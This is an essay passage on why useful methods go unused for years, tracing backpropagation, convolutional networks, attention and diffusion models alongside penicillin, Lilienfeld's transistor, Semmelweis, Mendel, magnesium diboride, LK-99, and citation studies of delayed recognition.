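Using GPUs well took rare skill. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues made a shallow convolutional network run four times as fast on a GPU, and in 2011 Dan Cireșan, working in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, made deep ones run 60 times as fast (Schmidhuber, 2021, *2011*). Schmidhuber says Cireșan's speed-up took a precise understanding of how GPUs work inside. Cireșan's network, DanNet, won four image-recognition contests in 2011 and 2012. Its error rate on traffic signs was 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for people.

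Specialists noticed DanNet, but the field as a whole switched to neural networks only after the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a program could make five guesses per image. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had not used neural networks, and their error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network they had trained on two GPUs. Its error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million weights, while a network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000. Even Li was incredulous. Understanding AI quotes her as saying that most people in the field had regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

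DanNet had already beaten strong competitors and, on one task, people. But traffic signs and Chinese characters are narrow subjects, and a sceptic could say neural networks had always been good at that sort of thing. ImageNet covered a wide range of everyday objects, and the established methods had made little progress on it in two years.

Engineering alone could not have produced AlexNet in 1989. Training it took about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is nearly three million times the arithmetic used to train the 1989 digit reader, and it would have taken more than 20,000 years on the same Sun workstation. The necessary chips and images were both available by 2009, and after that the main shortage was of people who could program GPUs well enough. Programming skill therefore explains at most about three years of the 23-year delay.

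### Attention, 1991 to 2017

A language model often needs information from a word hundreds of places earlier to predict the next word. With attention, the network gives each word a key, which is like a label on a file, and a value, which is like the file's content. To retrieve information, the network produces a query and compares it with all the keys to find similar ones.

Schmidhuber, then in Munich, described a system that did something close to this in a technical report of March 1991. He called it a fast weight programmer. One network, which learns slowly in the usual way, reads a sequence and rewrites the weights of a second network after every item. If v₁ is the value and k₁ the key of the first item, and so on, then in one version of the system

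fast weights after n items = v₁k₁ + v₂k₂ + … + vₙkₙ

output for query q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

The dot measures similarity by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. If the first key is (1, 0) with value 5 and the second is (0, 1) with value 7, the query (1, 0) gives 5 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 5, which is the value stored with the matching key.

Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out in 2021 that the formula for the output is also the formula for linear attention, a variant of the attention used in transformers that needs less computation. As the newsletter article *Five Months in Munich* (2026) explains, the two formulas match exactly if one leaves out a later step called normalisation.

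Standard transformers use a different formula, which copes better with overlapping keys. If we add a third file with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 9, the earlier formula answers the query (1, 0) with 5 + 9 × 0.6 = 10.4 instead of 5, because the new key partly overlaps the first one. Keys made of two numbers can keep only two files fully apart, and longer keys raise that limit without removing it. The transformer instead keeps every key and value separately. It raises the number e to the power of each similarity and divides by the total, so that the best match takes nearly all the weight. If the network has learned to make its similarities ten times larger, the three files get about 98.2%, 0.004% and 1.8% of the weight, and the output is about 5.07. However, every word has to be compared with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work.

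Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention into machine translation in 2014, though they had not started from the Munich reports. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed most of the other components from translation systems and built the transformer around attention. They ran several attention operations side by side in each layer, gave the network information about word order, and added normalisation and a training recipe that kept learning stable. The design also let a GPU process all the words of a training sentence at once, whereas older networks had to process them in order. After three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, the transformer beat the best published English-to-German translation systems by more than two points on the standard scale.

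Some AI methods could have run on very old computers. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that dbrll trained a transformer with 1,216 weights to reverse a row of eight digits on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours to train. Choosing a separate learning rate for each part of the network cut the estimate to 2.5 hours. Rewriting the program in assembly language, with whole-number arithmetic and lookup tables in place of exponentials, cut the training time to five and a half minutes.

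This is an impressive example of what engineering can do for a fixed idea. But dbrll knew beforehand that the design worked, checked the arithmetic in modern software and had AI tools to help. An ordinary program of a few lines can also reverse eight digits, so the result would not have persuaded anyone in 1976 to copy the method. Vaswani's team used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for its larger model, more than a hundred million times as many as the 1989 digit reader. Programming skill could not have closed that gap in 1991, and someone would still have had to invent the parts that the fast weight programmer lacked.

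### Diffusion models, 2015 to 2020

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. Take a photograph, add a little random noise, and repeat this a thousand times until only noise remains. Each small step is easy to reverse approximately, so a network can learn to do it. A network that has learned to reverse every step can begin with pure noise and end with a new picture. During training there is no need to add the noise step by step, because one formula jumps to any stage:

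noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues published the diffusion model in 2015, borrowing the mathematics from the physics of gases and heat. The method was complete and it ran, and they released their code. But its pictures were poor, apart from simple ones such as handwritten digits. The fashionable rival was the generative adversarial network, published in 2014, which trains one network to make pictures and another to spot the fakes. It produced sharper images in a single pass, while a diffusion model might need a thousand passes.

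Yang Song and Stefano Ermon revived interest in 2019 with a method that they had reached from a different direction. Their network learned which way to adjust a noisy picture to make it more like a real one. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that this was nearly the same thing as diffusion, and used the connection to change the training recipe. Their network's only job was to look at a noisy image and predict the noise in it:

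training error = (actual noise − predicted noise)²

In the theory, this error is multiplied by a different factor at each step, and the factors give the most weight to images with hardly any noise. Ho's team dropped these factors, so training put more weight on the difficult, very noisy images. They also used a better network, with some attention layers.

They measured the results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, with a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Song and Ermon had reached about 25. Ho's network scored 13.5 with the factors that the theory required. Removing those factors simplified the objective and lowered the score to 3.2, which was better than almost every earlier method.

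The choice of test mattered too. Sohl-Dickstein's team had judged their models mainly by the probability the models gave to real images. On that measure, Ho's model still trailed its best competitors in 2020, although its pictures were excellent.

Better engineering would almost have been enough here. Ho's team took about eleven hours to train on CIFAR-10 using one eight-core unit of Google's AI chips, and a good laboratory in 2015 could probably have done the same work on its GPUs in a few weeks. The type of network they adapted was also published in 2015. But nobody had a reason to try the simpler objective until Ho's team found one in the connection with Song and Ermon's work. A researcher who systematically varied the training objective might have found it without the theory.

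### The dispute over priority

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the famous names in deep learning took credit for older work. He credits Linnainmaa with backpropagation and Fukushima with the convolutional layout, and claims that his own group produced the first transformers with linear attention and the first generative adversarial networks in 1990 and 1991. He traces diffusion models to Christopher Jarzynski's work in physics in the 1990s. He describes the field as full of misattribution and plagiarism, some of it unintentional. He admits that his own team's prominence in this account looks like a conflict of interest, but considers it his duty to document what he knows. In June 2026 he restated the case in an essay about Munich in 1991. In the preface, David Ha of Sakana AI wrote that "virtually every core building block" of modern systems came from a few months of that year.

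The record supports Schmidhuber on backpropagation. The paper by Rumelhart and colleagues has four references, none of them to Linnainmaa or Werbos. Rumelhart later said that he hadn't known of Werbos's work and that perhaps "we should have done better scholarship". He counted at least three independent discoveries, but thought the earlier inventors had done little with theirs.

The usual reply to Schmidhuber is that a precursor is not a working system. *Five Months in Munich* agrees that publishing an idea in a technical report is different from making it work reliably on a large scale, but adds that it would be unfair to blame researchers in 1991 for lacking the computers of 2017. It adopts Schmidhuber's own rule that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising. gwern writes that the history of neural networks is "not one of being limited by ideas". There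 were many good ideas, but nobody could tell them from the bad ones without results.

Both sides can be right, because credit depends on who wrote an idea down first, while a method counts as hidden only if a reader could have built it. Linnainmaa's thesis meets that standard because it included a working Fortran program. The 1991 reports on fast weights do not contain enough to build a transformer.

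The date of the earliest precursor also depends on how loose a match one accepts. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer and make very deep networks trainable, became famous in 2015. Schmidhuber traces them to a 1991 thesis by his student Sepp Hochreiter, gwern traces them to the 1980s, and *backstory of backpropagation* traces them to a diagram in a book Frank Rosenblatt published in 1962. Someone searching backwards from a successful method will nearly always find something similar. That search never finds the old ideas that resembled nothing successful, so it gives little evidence of how often old ideas turn out to work.

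### How hidden the four methods were

| Method | Early version | Result that others copied | Delay | Would better engineering alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 16 years | For a small demonstration, yes; for a useful network, only at great expense |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years | Only from about 2009 |
| Attention | 1991 | 2017 | 26 years | No |
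| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 5 years | Very nearly |

Of these methods, only backpropagation was completely unknown to the people who needed it, and only for a time. Neural-network researchers didn't know about Linnainmaa's thesis, but starting in the early 1970s, Werbos told Minsky and Grossberg about the method, and they rejected it.

Specialists knew about the other three and undervalued them. Convolutional networks were reading cheques while most of the field considered them a dead end for harder pictures. Diffusion models had a published paper and public code. Fast weights are harder to classify. A small group knew of them, but the people who made attention famous reached it another way, and the exact match was noticed only after the transformer had succeeded. Rediscovering the 1991 reports earlier might have saved some effort but would not have produced a transformer.

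Diffusion best fits the literal hidden-method hypothesis, because its design was complete and a poor choice of objective held it back. It also had the shortest delay. Backpropagation had at least three independent inventors before 1986, and attention had two separate origins, so neither idea depended on one inventor's work. But this list includes only methods that someone eventually made work, so it leaves out any that are still hidden.

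## Case histories from other sciences

Five well-known discoveries from other sciences each went largely unused for about ten to fifty years. Each lacked something different: skilled chemists, a suitable material, a persuasive explanation, interested readers, or a single measurement. Penicillin is the closest match to the case of someone who has a working method but cannot show that it works.

### Penicillin and the missing chemists

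In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, found a mould growing on a dish of bacteria, surrounded by a zone where no bacteria grew. He named the active substance penicillin, found that it worked against several dangerous kinds of bacteria, and published his results in 1929. But the substance was unstable, and according to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017), Fleming could not purify it. For ten years nobody made progress in turning it into a drug.

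Fleming did try to have penicillin purified. According to a letter in Times Higher Education from a former colleague, two assistants, Frederick Ridley and Stuart Craddock, worked on the purification in 1928 and 1929. Both had just qualified as doctors, and only Ridley knew any biochemistry. They produced a partly purified extract, and then both left the hospital. Fleming, who knew no chemistry, sent the mould to anyone who asked for it, hoping that somebody else would succeed.

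He also had some evidence from patients. In 1929 he treated an assistant's eye infection with penicillin, with dramatic success. Henry (2019) notes in *Etymologia* that the pathologist Cecil Paine used it in Sheffield in 1930 to cure eye infections in newborn babies. A doctor can put a crude extract straight onto an eye, but an infection in the blood needs a much more concentrated drug.

Critics have asked why Fleming never injected penicillin into infected animals. According to the letter *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the fairy tale of penicillin*, he had found that blood serum quickly inactivated it, so he expected it to fail inside the body. That expectation was wrong, but finding out would have required a stronger extract and a few mice.

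Interest revived in the late 1930s, after the new sulfa drugs showed that a chemical could cure bacterial infections throughout the body. Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across the 1929 article and suggested to his supervisor, Howard Florey, that they isolate penicillin. Oxford already had Fleming's mould, because Florey's predecessor had asked for a sample for an unrelated test. Norman Heatley worked out how to grow it in quantity, Chain purified the extract, and Florey ran the animal experiments.

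In May 1940, as The New York Review of Books describes, Florey injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave four of them the extract. The next day those four were healthy and the others were dead. The experiment was tiny, but there are 70 ways to choose four mice out of eight. If the extract did nothing and four mice happened to survive anyway, there was only a 1 in 70 chance that they would be the four treated ones.

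Penicillin was still scarce. The first patient, an Oxford policeman treated in February 1941, improved within a day, but the supply ran out and he died. Florey and Heatley took the mould to a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where researchers greatly raised the yield by growing it in a waste product of making cornstarch. A strain from a mouldy cantaloupe produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. At the end of 1942 there was enough for fewer than 100 patients, and by September 1943 enough for the Allied armed forces.

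Fleming's position in 1929 was therefore close to the one the hidden-method hypothesis describes. He had something that worked but lacked the skill to show how well. But it was a team of specialists who had that skill, and one good assistant might not have been enough.

A Dutch company later tested the 1929 paper fairly directly. In 1943, under German occupation, the Netherlands Yeast and Spirit Factory began a secret penicillin project, and its executive officer later wrote that Fleming's article was the only publication they had. The company's scientists tested 18 strains of mould, chose the most active and made an extract from it. They isolated the drug itself with the help of a June 1944 Swiss journal article, passed on by a contact, that described the Allies' results. So Fleming's paper was enough to start a competent group in the right direction, but not enough for them to isolate the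 drug.

Historians have corrected parts of the popular story of penicillin. *The Penicillin Myth* points out that the laboratory window through which the mould supposedly blew in was rarely, if ever, open. The idea that Fleming did it alone comes largely from 1942, when he talked happily to reporters while Florey forbade his team to give interviews. Brunel University's *Myth about how science progresses is built on a misreading* attributes the delay to the fact that penicillin was hard to develop and its potential was not obvious.

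### A transistor before its materials

On 8 October 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a US patent on an amplifier with no moving parts and no vacuum tube. The Register's *The Transistor's Real Inventor?* (2007) dates the grant to 28 January 1930, and two related patents followed. Engineers would now call the device a field-effect transistor, the type of switch used throughout modern computer chips. The German engineer Oskar Heil applied for a patent on a similar device in 1934.

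In a field-effect transistor, current flows along a thin film, and a metal plate sits close to the film without touching it. A voltage on the plate pulls charge into the film or pushes it out, which changes how well the film conducts. A weak signal on the plate can therefore control a strong current.

The choice of material matters so much because a plate can add or remove at most about 10¹³ electrons per square centimetre before the insulation breaks down. A copper film one ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick contains nearly 10¹⁸ free electrons per square centimetre, so the plate changes its conductivity by only about 0.001%. A semiconductor film of the same thickness might contain 10¹², so the plate can switch the current fully on or off.

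Lilienfeld understood this. He specified a very thin film, and according to the Computer History Museum's *1926*, he proposed to make it from copper sulphide, a semiconductor. He could not have known that the surface of an ordinary semiconductor is full of traps, places where an electron gets stuck and can no longer carry current. A surface has about 10¹⁵ atoms per square centimetre, so if only one atom in a hundred holds a trap, the traps can take up all the charge the plate attracts.

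Other people tried to build field-effect transistors throughout the 1930s. William Shockley's group at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, tried in 1945 and failed, which led his colleague John Bardeen to propose that surface traps were to blame. The transistor that Bell Labs built in 1947 worked on a different principle. Field-effect transistors became practical only after researchers learned to make very pure crystals and, around 1960, to cover silicon with a layer of its own oxide that removed most of the traps.

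Lilienfeld also had few readers. Hackaday (2018) notes that he published this work only as patent applications, and IEEE-USA InSight describes the idea as forgotten for nearly two decades. AT&T's attorneys eventually read the patents closely and feared that Shockley's field-effect ideas would conflict with Lilienfeld's earlier claims, so they left Shockley off the first transistor patent application.

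People still disagree about whether Lilienfeld ever had a working device. In 1964 the physicist V. Bottom drew attention to the patents in Physics Today and asked whether the amplifiers had worked. J. B. Johnson of Bell Labs replied in the same magazine, in *More on the solid state amplifier and Dr Lilienfeld*, that he had tested the design and it did not work. That seemed to settle the matter until the 1990s, when R. G. Arns found a 1948 patent deposition in which Johnson had said the opposite.

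Even if one of Lilienfeld's devices did amplify a little, his case is a poor match for the hypothesis. He had the right principle, but so did Shockley, who had one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world and could not make it work either. More experimental skill would have helped Lilienfeld very little until somebody else had solved the problem of materials. A reader who found the patent in 1935 would have had a good idea but would have lacked the materials to build a working device.

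### Hand-washing without a theory

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students and their professors worked in the first, and midwives trained in the second. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* puts the death rate among mothers in the second clinic at around 3 to 4%. The obstetrician Ignaz Semmelweis later reported a rate of 11.4% in the first clinic for 1846. Childbed fever caused most of these deaths. An official commission that year blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen.

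Semmelweis, who had just become the first clinic's assistant, looked for differences between the two clinics. The midwives delivered babies with the mother lying on her side, so he introduced that position in his own clinic, but it had no effect. He also noticed that women who gave birth in the street on the way to hospital were less likely to die than those who got there in time.

In the spring of 1847, Semmelweis's friend Jakob Kolletschka, a professor, died of an infection after a cut during a post-mortem. Semmelweis saw that the symptoms resembled those of childbed fever. Unlike the midwives, the men in the first clinic went straight from dissecting corpses to examining women in labour. He concluded that the men were carrying something on their hands, and made them wash in a solution of chlorinated lime.

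In 1848, the first full year of handwashing in Semmelweis's clinic, 45 mothers died in about 3,500 births, a rate of 1.3%. At the old rate, about 400 would have died. Few medical discoveries of the century had such clear figures behind them, and any hospital could have repeated the experiment with a basin and some bleaching powder.

Semmelweis and his friends presented his idea poorly. According to *Ignaz Semmelweis*, he felt harassed, sulked and refused to publish, so his friends described the idea for him. They said that the danger came from corpses, but left out that living patients could also pass on the infection, which Semmelweis had realised by then. This gave his critics a good reason to dismiss the idea, because childbed fever also occurred where nobody had touched a corpse. He finally published a book in 1861, but *Pioneering Hand Hygiene* reports that doctors found it hard to read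 and ignored it.

He also had no theory of germs to explain how a trace of material too small to see could kill a healthy woman. Charles Meigs, a leading American obstetrician, asked why a contagion would strike women who had just given birth and spare everyone else. Others blamed bad air or infections of the bowel. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* records these objections and also the reason that popular versions usually put first, which is that Semmelweis's claim implied the doctors had been killing their own patients.

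Historians disagree about how much each of these reasons mattered. Zuzana Parusniková attributes the resistance mainly to his claim that the disease had a single cause, and partly to his inability to communicate with colleagues. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, a reply to her, argues instead that the early, incomplete version did the damage.

Semmelweis fits the hypothesis well in one respect, because his method worked and very few outsiders copied it. But he had no trouble making it work and had the numbers to prove it, so a more skilled experimenter could have added little. In 1847 he needed an editor and the germ theory, which came decades later.

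### Mendel's readers

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, spent eight years crossing varieties of garden pea. He reported the results in two lectures in February and March 1865 and in a paper in 1866. Abbott and Fairbanks (2016) translate the paper in *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel*.

When Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants that had round seeds with pea plants that had wrinkled ones, all the hybrid seeds were round. He then let the hybrids fertilise themselves, and they produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He found much the same ratio for six other traits, and the average for all seven was 2.98 to 1.

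His explanation, in modern notation, is that each hybrid carries one element for round seeds (A) and one for wrinkled seeds (a), and passes on either with equal chance. The offspring of two such plants are then

¼ AA + ½ Aa + ¼ aa

The first two kinds look round, which gives the ratio of 3 to 1. Two-thirds of the plants grown from round seeds should therefore be hybrids. Mendel grew 565 of them to check. About 377 should have produced both round and wrinkled seeds, and 372 did.

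The popular story that Mendel's lectures met with silence and his paper was then lost in an obscure journal until 1900 is mostly wrong. Moore, in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, cites evidence of lively discussion after both lectures, and newspapers reported on them. Gliboff (2015), in *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics*, found that the journal had more than 300 subscribers and that the major research libraries of Europe held copies. Mendel also ordered forty offprints. The historians Olby and Gautrey, in *Eleven references to Mendel before 1900*, counted the references to him in print.

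Charles Darwin owned a book that summarized Mendel's experiments, but he never cut open the pages they were on (Fairbanks, 2019, *Mendel and Darwin*). The botanist Carl von Nägeli read Mendel's paper and exchanged letters with him from 1867 to 1873. But Nägeli did not believe that a plant bred from hybrids could ever be completely free of the other parent's element, and he expected Mendel's pure lines to start varying again.

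Gliboff thinks readers had good reason not to be impressed. Breeders had published a confusing mass of results, many of which contradicted Mendel's. One breeder reported that crosses between wild and tame rats always took after the wild parent, and another that the young of several rodent species always took after the father. Mendel's own beans produced a range of flower colours instead of two. He correctly suggested that several elements might affect one trait, but he did not follow this up. His next plant, hawkweed, bred true instead of splitting three to one because its seeds usually form without fertilisation, which nobody knew then.

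A deeper dispute concerns what Mendel was trying to do. Moore argues that Mendel's paper was ordinary work on hybrids, that it stated none of "Mendel's laws", and that it became famous mainly because two of the botanists who found it in 1900, Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns, quarrelled over who had been first. Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018), in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, reply that Mendel's paper is unmistakably about the rules of inheritance. They point to Nägeli, who wrote to Mendel about inherited characters, and to Mendel's abbot, who asked a meeting of sheep breeders in 1837 what is inherited and how. Their reading better fits the test on the 565 plants, which had little purpose except to check a rule of inheritance.

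The events of 1900 also bear on whether old papers are worth finding. If de Vries, Correns and Erich von Tschermak all worked out the 3 to 1 rule independently, as they said, then science would have had it in 1900 without Mendel. Moore doubts that they did. One of de Vries's crosses produced 99 hairy plants and 54 hairless ones. He first described this as two-thirds to one-third, then in 1900 changed it to three-quarters to one-quarter, although a true 3 to 1 ratio would have given about 115 and 38. If Moore is right, de Vries had looked at his own plants for years without seeing the pattern, and saw it only when he read Mendel's 34-year-old paper.

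Mendel demonstrated his result almost perfectly on peas. But he had no readers with a use for it, and no students or collaborators to extend it to other species and sort out the exceptions.

### A superconductor on the shelf

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In January 2001 a Japanese group led by Jun Akimitsu announced that magnesium diboride does so at 39 K (−234 °C). The previous record for conventional superconductors, in which vibrations of the atoms pair up the electrons, was 23 K. According to *Design for a Room Temperature Superconductor*, some physicists in the late 1970s thought 30 K was about the limit.

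Chemists had known about magnesium diboride since the early 1950s, and somebody had even grown single crystals of it. *Chemistry and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2010) describes it as a standard reagent that is stable in air. To find out that it superconducts, somebody only had to cool a sample with liquid helium and measure its resistance.

*An Overview of the Basic Physical Properties of MgB2* refers to extensive searches for superconductors over the previous 80 years. In 1929 Walther Meissner even used his scarce liquid helium to test copper sulphide, an unpromising material. Researchers had also tested many close relatives of magnesium diboride in which a transition metal replaces the magnesium. They skipped magnesium itself because it has no available d-electrons. They were following a theory that good superconductors have this type of electron, and it was wrong in this case.

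That explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it, because people rarely record why they did not do an experiment. Bud'ko and Canfield (2015), in *Superconductivity of magnesium diboride*, say they can only guess at the reason. *What Tc can teach about superconductivity* suggests that the compound was awkward to make because magnesium and boron melt at such different temperatures. This can only be a small part of the answer, since a physicist could get the compound ready-made.

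After superconductivity in MgB2 was announced, physicists worked out the material's basic properties and the theory in less than a year. *Review of superconducting properties of MgB2* counts more than 260 studies by the end of July 2001. Working with the material had not required better equipment or a rare skill.

Magnesium diboride therefore doesn't support the idea of a frustrated inventor, because nobody had claimed that it superconducted, or tried and failed to show it. Of the five cases, though, it gives a confident expert the most reason to worry, because it shows that a large and competent field can miss a valuable result for half a century when an easy test would have revealed it.

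### LK-99 and the ideas nobody remembers

All five discoveries turned out to be right, which is why people still tell their stories. A fair comparison also needs a claim that looked similar at the start but was wrong.

In July 2023 a South Korean team posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They said it superconducted at ordinary pressure up to about 378 K, hotter than boiling water. No established superconductor works above about 135 K at ordinary pressure. The team reported a sharp drop in resistance, and a piece of LK-99 appeared to levitate over a magnet. *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) describes the "outburst of worldwide exuberance" that followed.

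The claim that LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor was badly presented. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) attributes other laboratories' varied results to the lack of a precise recipe, since their samples were uneven mixtures. Some of these results looked encouraging at first. One group reported superconductivity below 110 K, and another reported levitation up to about 325 K.

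Within weeks, however, other researchers found a mundane explanation. The recipe also produces some copper sulphide, which changes its crystal structure near 400 K. As it cools through this change, its resistance falls by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which looks like a fall to zero on a graph with a linear scale. In August, Zhu and colleagues measured a mixture of LK-99 and copper sulphide (*First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, 2023). The resistance dropped sharply at the temperature that the Korean team had reported, but not to zero.

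In September, *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reported that washing out the copper sulphide left a semiconductor that magnets weakly repel. By November, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, had reproduced every oddity in the original electrical and magnetic measurements and traced them all to the copper sulphide impurity.

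The Korean team had honest measurements of a real effect, a strong conviction, a vague recipe and a result that others struggled to repeat. Someone defending a neglected genius would list the same features. If other laboratories had ignored the preprints, LK-99 might now be seen as a possible lost breakthrough, and its supporters could say that nobody had ever made a pure enough sample. Many laboratories did check, because the discovery would have been enormously valuable and the ingredients were cheap.

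Historians never write about most neglected ideas. If an idea is right, somebody may eventually rediscover it, and historians then write about the delay, but a wrong idea usually stays neglected. Judging neglected ideas by the famous examples is therefore survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that remain visible.

A formula shows how misleading this can be. Let r be the share of neglected ideas that are right, a the chance that a right one later becomes famous, and b the chance that a wrong one does. Then

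share of famous neglected ideas that were right = r·a ÷ (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

Suppose half of the right ideas become famous, but only one wrong idea in 10,000 does. If 1% of neglected ideas are right, then 98% of famous ideas are right. If only 0.1% of neglected ideas are right, 83% of famous ideas still are. The share of neglected ideas that are right can therefore fall tenfold while the history books look similar. These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever right ideas are far more likely to become famous than wrong ones.

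We can therefore infer almost nothing from the five cases about the odds for the next neglected claim. Even the reasons for the delays may be a biased sample. A discovery held up by the lack of a purification method or a better crystal had a good chance of being revived once other people developed those things, but an idea that depended on one person's unpublished knowledge may have been lost when that person died.

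Among the AI cases, diffusion models most resemble penicillin, and the 1991 fast weight programmer is closer to Lilienfeld's transistor. An AI claim that a student can test overnight on one graphics chip should get a quick answer, as LK-99 did, if it is publicized widely enough. A method will not get such a check if its advantage appears only in a training run costing millions of dollars, or if the experiment is cheap but nobody thinks it is worth doing, as with cooling magnesium diboride.

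## Counts of overlooked results: citation records and literature searches

We can't judge how common delays are from famous ones. A count is fairer because it applies one rule to every paper in a database, or every question on a list, whether or not anything came of it. Citation researchers have counted neglected papers for decades. Since late 2025, mathematicians have also used AI tools to look for already published answers to long lists of open problems.

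### A score for late recognition

Citation researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if other scientists ignored it for years and then began to cite it heavily. The number of such papers depends a lot on the cutoffs chosen for years and citations. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided setting these cutoffs by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient.

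The score compares a paper's real citation history with a straight line. The line starts at the number of citations the paper received in the year it came out (year 0) and ends at its peak, the year in which it received the most. If c₀ is the number of citations in year 0, cₜ the number in year t, and p the peak year, then

line in year t = c₀ + (cₚ − c₀) × t ÷ p

B = the sum, over every year from 0 to p, of (line in year t − cₜ) ÷ (cₜ or 1, whichever is larger)

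Suppose a paper gets no citations in year 0, one a year for the next nine years, and 100 in year ten. The line rises by ten a year. In year 1 it stands at 10 and the paper has 1 citation, so the gap is 9. The gap is 19 in year 2 and keeps growing until it reaches 89 in year 9. In year 0 and year ten the paper is on the line and the gap is zero. The score is therefore

B = 9 + 19 + 29 + … + 89 = 441

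Because of the division, early citations lower the score sharply. The same paper would have scored only 36 if it had received ten citations a year instead of one during those nine years. A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak scores 0.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers published between 1900 and 2011, using the Web of Science, a large index of journal articles. The imaginary paper's score of 441 would put it in the top 1,000, for which the cut-off was about 318. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete came fourteenth, and its citations began to rise sharply in 1994.

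The scores range continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from the rest. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. They also used physics papers to test whether chance could explain the high scores. When they shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one, the highest score was 30, whereas one real physics paper scored 1,722. A model in which papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have could not reproduce the high scores either.

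Late readers often worked in other disciplines. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. This fits the idea that some results go unused because the people who need them work in a different field.

But a high score does not always mean that a paper was overlooked. One of the top papers, published by the statistician Karl Pearson in 1901, introduced principal component analysis, a way of finding the main patterns of variation in a table of data. Its citations took off in 2002, but statisticians had already been using the technique for decades without citing Pearson. The second-highest score belongs to a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide. Its citations took off in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, a single layer of graphite. The recipe had always worked, but few people needed it until chemists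 wanted to make graphene in bulk.

### Why another study called it a myth

Eleven years earlier, Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, had introduced the term "delayed recognition" in 1980. He and Glänzel followed 450,000 articles from the index's 1980 edition. They counted an article if it was rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next fifteen, with at least 50 citations or ten times a figure based on the journal's average. They wrote that actual cases are rare, though most scientists can name an example such as Mendel. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, summarise this work as concluding that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

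The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Glänzel and Garfield followed each article for twenty years, so they could not have caught a delay like Freundlich's or Pearson's. A paper that nobody cites until year ten, when it gets ten citations, has a beauty coefficient of 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. A score of about 33 was enough for the top 1% in Ke and colleagues' data, but Glänzel and Garfield would not have counted this paper because they required at least 50 citations.

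Ke and colleagues showed that there is no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, but the extreme cases can still be exceptional. Height also varies continuously, yet very few people are over seven feet tall. A hidden method important enough to change AI would have to be near the extreme of late recognition, where long neglect is followed by very wide use.

Whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition can depend on the criteria used. Mir and Ausloos tested Garfield's own 1980 article on the subject against two sets. Garfield's criteria required at most ten citations in the first ten years and a tenfold increase by year twenty. The article failed them, partly because Garfield had cited it sixteen times himself by 1990. It met the criteria of Anthony van Raan of Leiden University, which exclude self-citations. Without those, the article had ten citations in 25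 years, then twenty more between 2007 and 2010. The total count was also uncertain, since three databases listed 45, 93 and 205 citations for the article.

### Engineering, computer science and patents

Van Raan, who coined the term "sleeping beauty" for such papers, also counted them in engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015), he looked for papers from 1980 to 1994 that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. Of the 1,155,532 papers that met the first condition, 367 also met the second, or about 1 in 3,150.

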